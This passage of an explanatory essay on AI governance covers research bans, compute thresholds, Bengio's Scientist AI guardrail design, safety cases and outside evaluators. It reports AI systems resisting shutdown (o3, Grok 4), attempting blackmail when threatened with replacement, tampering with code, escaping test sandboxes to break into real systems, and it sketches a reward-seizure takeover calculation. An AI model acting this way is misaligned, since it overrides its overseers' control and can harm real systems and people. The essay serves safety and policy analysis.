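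A law would also have to define "sufficiently capable". Cohen proposed using a list of dangerous abilities and an estimate of the resources needed to produce them. One rough measure of those resources is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). He suggested 10 to the power of twenty-something, then perhaps thirty-something, but did not settle on a figure. He expected any such rule to stop some harmless agents, but thought it would be too risky to wait for a more precise one.

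### How research can cause the harm

Red Sky Alliance describes cases in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI escaped their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations, reached the internet and in some cases broke into real systems. None of this required a product release. These cases show how research could cause harm, but they don't show that the harm could be irreversible, because people were able to repair the damage. They are also an argument for better containment, which a laboratory could adopt without giving up any research.

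Research can also be dangerous because other people learn from it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year as researchers find better methods. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and a treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. At that rate, someone could train the same model within the limit in a little over four years. After about eight and a half years, it would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not provide for monitoring training below that level.

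This calculation answers the objection that governments need to control only large computers, because ideas are harmless until someone uses them on one. If the ideas keep improving, governments must control smaller and smaller computers, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep a limit on computing power effective.

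The rate of three is an average, and future progress may be slower or faster. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A steady decline in the computation needed would give governments some warning that their limits were failing, but a jump might not.

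### What a partial stop buys

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They add that nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence, so these periods might cover most of the remaining distance or very little of it.

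Some researchers expect AI to do much of the safety work in that time, in which case a short stop might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, and that systems able to solve them may themselves be dangerous. A stop could make the restart more abrupt, since chip makers could keep making chips while training was paused. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its governing council limit annual chip production, partly to prevent a stockpile.

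More's objection, that careful groups would stop while reckless ones continued, is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues largely accept it, which is why they want a stop that covers every country. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest of the four when used to justify one company or country stopping alone for long. It better supports a short stop that gives governments time to agree on a wider one.

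A partial stop also reduces the number of projects that could go wrong. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all ten avoid disaster is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one disaster, even though each team can truthfully describe its own project as 98% safe. If five of the ten stop, the chance of at least one disaster falls to just under 10%.

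The risks may not be independent, since laboratories use similar methods and learn from each other. In the extreme case, all ten projects share one possible flaw, and either all of them cause a disaster or none does. The total risk is then only 2%, and stopping nine projects would not reduce it. In an intermediate case, the common method has a 10% chance of being flawed, and if it is, each project has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each project's own risk is still 2%.

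| Projects that continue | Independent risks | Partly shared risk | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When projects share a risk, the total risk is smaller, but stopping only some of them is less useful. Checking their common method becomes more valuable, because finding and fixing one flaw would protect every project. Experience with earlier projects also becomes more informative about later ones. In the intermediate case, if nine projects finish safely, the risk from the tenth falls from 2% to about 0.3%, whereas with independent risks it stays at 2%. The lower figure holds only if the tenth agent is no more capable than the others, and Cohen's warning is about the case where it is more capable.

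Competition can increase the risk of each project. If each team cut back its testing to keep up with the rest, and that raised every project's risk from 2% to 3%, the combined risk from ten independent projects would be 26%. Stopping some of them might then also make the others safer.

### Giving up fully autonomous agents

The four premises leave open which research to give up. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face propose drawing the line just below the top of their five-level scale. At the lowest level, a simple processor might print a travel itinerary, and its output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, a router decides whether a request goes to the flight program or the hotel program, both written by people. The third and fourth levels are the tool call and the multi-step agent.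 The fifth is the fully autonomous agent, which could write a new program to deal with an airline that nobody had connected to the system.

Mitchell and her colleagues examined how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They judge that more autonomy raises the risk for nine of them and brings both benefits and risks for the other five, which include efficiency and helpfulness to the user.

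Errors are the simplest example. A wrong answer from a simple processor has no further effect by itself, and a person may notice it. In a tool call, an error can lead the model to pick the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent, one mistake leads to others before anyone looks. Privacy risks grow because an agent needs access to calendars, contacts and accounts, and can pass information between them. Safety risks grow because individually harmless actions can be harmful in combination. An agent that operates a computer as a person would may also delete files or spend money without setting off any alarms.

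Mitchell and her colleagues oppose building agents at the fifth level because those agents write their own code. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block that no developer had foreseen. The researchers cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, and the researchers want people to remain able to overrule computers in this way.

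This analysis draws on published research, product descriptions and industry surveys. It gives plausible reasons why risk should rise with autonomy, but no measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. One of the nine ratings is also doubtful, because the researchers mark the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy but explain that even the simplest systems carry them.

They consider the arguments that full autonomy would help scientists understand human intelligence, and that a general AI able to address problems such as hunger would need it. They reply that people should keep some control over any such system, and they find "no clear benefit" in giving it up completely.

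That judgement depends on what counts as full autonomy. Their scale puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, including the ordinary coding agents that AI companies now use for much of their work and that clearly have benefits. Elsewhere they describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban on that would still permit a coding agent in a sealed environment. This rule is easier to defend, but it works only if agents stay inside the environment, and the escapes of 2026 show that they sometimes get out.

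Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a three-level scale of autonomy, on which a system can pursue objectives that people set, adapt to changes around it, or develop its own objectives. They oppose the third level when it lacks responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes new programs to finish a user's task could therefore be fully autonomous by Mitchell and her colleagues' definition but not by this one.

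### A draft agreement on forbidden research

Scher and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The prohibition is strict enough that nobody could train an equivalent of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the same way, because that took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could still use existing models.

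Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. It lists four categories:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computation
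- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Another version of the treaty text has a fifth category, research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues cover this research by applying Article VIII to every approach to AI. They worry that a different approach might need so little computing power that limits on chips would not affect it.

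The draft divides restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let an international body review it, and they would have to prevent prohibited research altogether. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work, or help with it in another country. The international body, not the draft, would assign the four categories to these classes, and it could change its decisions later. This flexibility is useful in a field that moves quickly, but a researcher who read the agreement would not know which work was illegal.

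Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A laboratory could probably build an agent that ran one kind of chemical experiment for a month, but probably could not study how to make general-purpose models plan for that long. The same training method might serve both purposes, so reviewers would have to decide whether a narrow project was producing a general technique.

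Checking compliance raises its own problems, and enforcement could be dangerous. The draft agreement starts with measures such as sanctions but permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, including against countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they have overestimated that threat, the agreement could cause a war over research that was not dangerous.

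They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply depends on people being able to control a superintelligence, whereas their main argument for the ban is that nobody knows how. Readers who worry more about human misuse than about loss of control may still find it persuasive.

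### When the restrictions would end

The largest public call for a ban came in late 2025, when tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the public could refuse a superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe. The demand, as they quote it, does not specify which research leads to superintelligence, a gap that Article VIII is meant to fill.

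Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions, without settling the details. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to carry the work forward. They might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. The restrictions have no set end date and would stay in place until the conditions were met, which could take decades.

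Cohen would also relax his ban once researchers could verify that an advanced planner was safe. Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on theirs because they think some of their arguments will always apply. One is that AI trained on human data picks up human faults such as prejudice and deception, which have persisted for generations.

The demand for a record of success conflicts with Cohen's argument about tests. While the ban lasted, researchers could build that record only on systems too weak to be forbidden. Cohen expects that methods could succeed on such systems for years and then fail on the first agent able to recognise a test. Governments would therefore need a theory of why a method should still work on more capable agents, and nobody has said what would count as one. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to decide before such a theory exists, if they feared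 that a secret project would build superintelligence first.

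## The case for making agents safe by design

People who favour making agents safe by design want to remove the features that make agents dangerous and keep most of the benefits. Michael Cohen, whose doubts about testing support one of the proposed bans, also co-wrote the most detailed plan for building powerful AI without dangerous agents. Its lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio (2025) identified unchecked agency as the greatest threat AI poses to public safety. Curing a disease requires knowing how it works, but Bengio sees no need for the machine that supplies this knowledge to have aims of its own.

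### Which features make an agent dangerous

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's team divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to a system, such as sending an email or moving a robot arm. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The team argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters.

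Current training methods can give a model goals that nobody chose. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, who want things, including to stay alive. Developers then reward it for answers that users like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this second stage as training a model to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. Flattery is a mild result, but the fear is that the same pressure could make a more capable model deceive people or resist being shut down.

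### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's team call their alternative Scientist AI. It would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only kind of action would be to answer a question with a probability. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

Scientist AI weighs theories by Bayes' rule. A theory's weight is proportional to how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a prior probability that favours simplicity. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage the liver, and two equally simple theories fit the data equally well. One puts the chance of damage at 1% and the other at 60%. Scientist AI would average them and answer 30.5%. An ordinary neural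 network might settle on the first theory and answer 1%, because standard training doesn't push it to keep both.

Most of the available data is text, which contains lies and mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes rewriting the text before training. For example, an article claiming that a bank is sound would become a record that a certain author made the claim on a certain date. Whether the bank is sound would be a separate unknown, which the system would have to estimate from all the evidence. The system could then learn about liars without learning to lie.

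The other safeguard, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that nobody rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. Suppose a company kept whichever version of a forecasting model was right most often. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, so the company might end up selecting a model whose forecasts cause bank failures. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data. Developers could add later events to the data for the next version, but could not use them to choose between versions of the current one.

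The system would also keep no memory between questions. Users could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which would rule out a self-fulfilling forecast.

### Planning experiments without an agent

Scientists collect data, form theories, choose an experiment that could distinguish between them, and repeat the process with the result. Bengio's team think a system without goals could help at every stage. It would rank experiments by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is right.

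Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Experiment A has a 90% chance of a positive result under both theories, so it provides no information about which is true. Experiment B has a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and 10% under the other, so either result would raise the probability of one theory from 50% to 90%. Settling the question would take one bit of information, and B is expected to provide about 0.53 bits.

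Nobody can list every possible experiment, so the team would train a generator that proposes informative ones more often. The system would pick a candidate experiment and a relevant theory, then simulate a result as if the theory were true. The team would use many such simulations to train a second network to estimate information gain quickly, and the generator would learn from those estimates. A separate check would remove any dangerous or unethical experiments before people carried out the rest.

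### Screening another system's actions

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, a check that another system's actions must pass before they take effect. Suppose the laboratory's month-long agent wants to delete old customer records to free up storage, and its rules forbid it to harm customers. The guardrail would work in three steps:

1. It lists the plausible readings of the rule. "Harm" might mean physical injury, or it might include losing data that a customer needs.
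2. It estimates the probability that the action breaks the rule on at least one of these readings. Deleting the records injures nobody, but might have a 20% chance of destroying something a customer needs.
3. It blocks the action if the probability is above a limit that people have set, such as 1%.

The agent therefore gains nothing by finding a convenient reading of its instructions. However, the guardrail will also block many harmless actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Developers would therefore have to build a predictor as capable as the best agents before they could rely on it to control them. Even then, the team say more research is needed to find out whether the guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals.

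### What exists so far

By mid-2026, LawZero had published designs, proofs and early experiments, but not a working Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training text must achieve, but don't give a complete method. Researchers have used the proposed techniques for weighing many theories at once only in particular domains, and only with theories short enough for small networks to generate. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

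The nearer goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio's team would make it by retraining an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. That model would already have learned to imitate people, a source of unwanted goals that the full design avoids. The guardrail's success would therefore provide little evidence about whether the full design works.

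In one experiment in LawZero's *Research*, researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing open models while the models read a passage, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training, so a model might be able to use this as a clue that it is in training. The experiment does not show that any model does so, but it is a reason to want a system with no motive to behave differently in training, which is what Scientist AI is supposed to be.

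### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Training starts from random settings, so it could end with any of a huge number of possible predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. They sort the possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that

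probability of ending with a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These values are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones in practice. The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

*R* should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users, while the guardrail wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer the figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because a single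 misconception, such as the belief that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000. If one predictor in 1,000 had a misconception that was enough to cause the harm, *R* would be at least one in 1,000.

*C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It might still favour them by accident. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but a search that found none would not confirm it.

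Even with an ideal predictor, the guardrail could let through a series of small risks that add up to a large one. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose it allows the month-long agent 1,000 actions, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If the increases add up, they come to 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole period of use, but leave the details to later work. They also assume that doing nothing is safe, which would be false for an agent halfway through repairing a power station.

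The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data, or interactions between predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. There is still a trade-off between safety and autonomy, because a customer who wants a month of work done needs more than a list of probabilities.

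### Milder limits on ordinary agents

A developer can also keep the agent but restrict it, for example by making later rewards count for less, which shortens its planning horizon. Suppose honest work earns an agent one unit of reward a day. Seizing control of its own reward signal would take 30 days without reward and then bring ten units a day. If the agent values each day's reward at 95% of the previous day's, the takeover is worth about twice as much to it as honest work. At 92%, the takeover is worth about 0.8 times as much, so the agent has no reason to attempt it.

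But if a reward keeps only 92% of its value with each day of delay, a reward at the end of a month-long project counts for only 8% of its full value. The agent would neglect the project whenever it could earn something sooner. The limit also fails if a takeover is quicker than the designer expected. Even at 92%, a takeover that took five days would be worth more than six times as much to the agent as honest work. The numbers are invented, but any such limit protects people only if it is shorter than the fastest harmful plan, and nobody knows how long that plan would take.

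Another option is to restrict what an agent knows and what it can do. A driving system may plan well, but it has learned only about roads and can only steer, accelerate and brake. Each such system is less general, so a company would need many of them to replace one general agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that narrow systems might also collude.

Partial autonomy leaves some decisions to people. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes three ways to design for it. Developers can restrict the tools an agent uses without supervision, build a shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the agent agrees, and avoid setting tasks that an agent could finish only by blocking its supervisors. For the month-long agent, a timer on a separate machine could cut the power every evening, which is safer than asking the agent to stop.

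A month-long project needs an agent that persists when things go wrong, but Chin points out that the same persistence can make it resist correction. The agent has to work around a broken server but accept an order to stop, although both prevent it from finishing its task.

### Evidence that design choices matter

Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave several models maths problems and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. After Palisade strengthened and clarified the instruction, xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Chin takes the differences between companies' models as evidence that the behaviour comes from choices in training, so better choices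 could reduce it. The results for Grok 4 also show that instructions are a poor substitute for safe design.

Training has largely removed at least one known failure. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut them down, and several models tried to blackmail him. According to Chin, Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Later Claude models had rates at or near zero. But Anthropic's researchers found four other problems in high-risk tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

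The evidence shows that developers cannot assume that fixing one known failure has fixed the others. It does not establish Chin's stronger conclusion, that the underlying motive survives when developers remove one symptom of it, because a model that helps with fraud may be obeying its user rather than protecting itself. Models were also more likely to attempt blackmail when their reasoning treated the situation as real, so a test score near zero may understate the risk. However, the researchers had deliberately removed the harmless options, and Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in ordinary use.

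The escapes from test environments in 2026 show that limits on an agent's actions can fail too.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio's team accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop. A short program could ask Scientist AI what a skilled negotiator would do next to win a contract, carry out the answer, and add the outcome to the next question. The program would supply the goal, actions and memory that the predictor lacks, and the predictor would not need retraining.

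One reply is that others could inspect the agent's goal, because someone has written it into a program, whereas an ordinary agent may have goals hidden among billions of weights. This is an advantage, but a visible goal can still be dangerous. If the goal is to win a contract, for example, deceit may help to achieve it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that asking for the plans most likely to succeed could have much the same effect as training an agent to maximise reward.

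A second copy of Scientist AI could screen each step of the loop, which would protect people from a careless user. But a thief or a hostile government with its own copy of the system could leave this guardrail out. Bengio's team say technical measures cannot solve this problem alone and call for laws and treaties as well. Safety by design therefore still depends on someone controlling who has the system and how they use it.

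LawZero is itself working on agents built from the predictor, the kind of product that AI companies most want to sell, but the proof does not cover them. Even scientific research could become a loop if a robotic laboratory automatically carried out each experiment the system proposed. A system seeking the most informative results might then find that tampering with the instruments was an easy way to get them. The team would bar the system from proposing such tampering, but the designers would have to recognise every form of it.

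Bengio also hopes that Scientist AI will help people build safe superintelligence. This would be a version of recursive self-improvement with people still in charge. One advantage is that a predictor without goals would have no reason to plant flaws in the successor it helped design, as an agent with hidden goals might. But developers could use the same help to build an ordinary agent faster.

### Could safety work make a later failure worse?

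In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask whether safety measures could do harm even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure is certain. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
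2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

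Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 100,000. If safety measures only delay the failure, 90,000 more people die. If they also create a 95% chance that the later failure never happens, the expected number of deaths falls to 5,000. When the later failure would kill ten times as many people, safety measures save lives on average if they bring its probability below one in ten.

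Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures must become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful. If the later failure were a million times as bad, its probability would have to be below one in a million. They doubt that anyone could achieve this, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing all harm takes a precision that causing harm does not. Even if defences are usually stronger than the dangers, a brief lapse could be enough for disaster. These general reasons for pessimism do not show that any particular design will fail. The argument also weakens if the harm from a failure has a limit. Once AI is able to kill everyone, delaying the failure further may add little to the damage, and it gives people more time to live.

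A critic could instead reject the second premise and try to limit the damage from a failure, as a mat under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that some damage cannot be undone, and that such measures may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab as she falls. These might be worth providing even though she would climb higher with them.

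Another reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. In Cappelen and colleagues' own example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much larger, but 2,000 more people survive. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right, but they doubt that AI is similar, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and because AI that seems safe might attract more investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

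The chalk comparison fits some design measures better than others. It fits well for a guardrail that gives companies the confidence to release stronger agents. A short planning horizon or a lack of tools is more like a rope that keeps the climber near the ground, as long as nobody relaxes these limits when the agent seems to be doing well. Scientist AI could be like either, depending on whether people use it in place of powerful agents or as a reason to build them.

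The argument also compares only two ways of continuing the climb. If the climber could still turn back, her friends would do better to persuade her to come down than to refuse her the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument.

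## The case for allowing risky research under supervision

Limits built into an agent protect people only while whoever runs the agent keeps those limits in place. Supporters of oversight therefore want someone other than the researchers to decide whether dangerous work goes ahead. They think very few kinds of research should be banned. A laboratory would need permission to do dangerous research, and would get it by providing evidence that it could manage the danger.

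Amodei holds a version of this view. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, both of which a law could regulate.

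Whether supervision is better than a ban depends partly on how bad the worst result would be. Suppose that one of 20 proposed projects would cause a disaster, that nobody knows which, and that each of the other 19 would bring one unit of benefit. A review board would stop the dangerous project 80% of the time and wrongly stop 10% of the harmless ones. Banning all 20 projects brings no benefit and no disaster, while allowing them all without review brings 19 units of benefit and a certain disaster. Supervision brings 17.1 units on average and a one-in-five chance of disaster, so it is the best policy if the disaster would do between about 2.4 and 86 units of harm. If the disaster would be smaller, the board blocks more benefit than the harm it prevents, and if it would be larger, a ban is better. A board that caught 99% of dangerous projects would raise the upper limit to 1,710 units. These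 numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect extinction find supervision too weak, while people who expect serious but limited harm find a ban excessive.

### Review before a project starts

A project is easiest to change before anyone has spent money on it or learned a dangerous method from it. Stanford University tried reviewing AI research at this early stage. University ethics boards usually consider only the risks to people who take part in a study, so a project that trains software on existing data may pass without anyone asking what the software could do to society. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe a panel they set up to fill this gap. Researchers applying to a large AI grant programme had to state the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. They then worked through the statement with academics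 from several disciplines, and could not receive the grant until they had completed the process.

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the review over one year. All the researchers they surveyed were willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their research. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the failure to include the people affected, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning that someone could use the results to do harm.

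The trial is good evidence that researchers will accept early review, but much weaker evidence that review prevents disasters. Bernstein and colleagues evaluated their own scheme, they relied on what researchers told them, and a researcher can improve a dataset far more easily than make a dangerous training method safe. The panel's power also came from control of grant money, which a company with its own funds does not need.

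Inside companies, review tends to begin later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into sandboxed research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Amodei wants a law that would start review sooner, by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Such a law would still not cover the small experiments in which researchers work out the training method.

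### Capability thresholds

Reviewers cannot study every experiment closely, so they need a way to tell when to look harder. They can use a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a stop. For the month-long agent, the threshold might be finishing half of a set of week-long programming tasks without help. The laboratory would only have to report the agent's scores until it reached that threshold, and would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough before training the agent any further.

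METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of company policies, found that they called for tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, because a low score may mean only that the testers used the model badly. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak.

The best-known condition of this kind was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) relies instead on published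 safety goals and regular risk reports, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions, and that the new policy is built for flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not keep, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies respond. Both can be right. A pledge that a company abandons under competition is a poor safeguard, and a company that admits this has strengthened the case for a rule that also binds its competitors. When Anthropic later met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the new policy did not require it to stop.

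OpenAI also wants thresholds that apply to every leading company. Its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed shared standards, including limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set level of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI would mainly ask whether people could still monitor what the model was doing, since it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

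### A safety case before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries and stresses that each case concerns a particular context. A case for training the month-long agent might claim that the agent cannot reach the internet. The laboratory would have to explain why, for instance because the training computers have no outside connection, and support this with records of skilled attackers trying to find one. A reviewer could then challenge each step separately, which is much harder with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

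*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers might use safety cases to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that used reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases its "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

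The guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
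4. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan for pausing every run that depends on it.

The individual veto is useful because any reviewer who spots a fatal flaw can block the research. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers share an employer and read the same documents, so they would probably miss many of the same flaws.

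Michael Cohen's argument about testing also applies to safety cases, since one that depends on good behaviour in tests is worthless if the agent can recognise the tests. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should watch for models that change their behaviour when they notice a test, and must also use containment, which can work whatever the agent intends. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and by 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases.

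### Embedded evaluators

A company can choose which evidence to include in its safety case, which limits how far the case can be trusted. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for what the case leaves out. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's conditions for such evaluators, who need the expertise to notice when a test has failed because a model was pretending, financial and operational independence, enough access to see how the company trained a model, and freedom to publish.

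Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those with the least access carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only group with employee-like access, can also publish without approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

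Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture matters for recursive self-improvement, because someone checking whether an agent has found a much better way to build models may need to see how the company builds them now.

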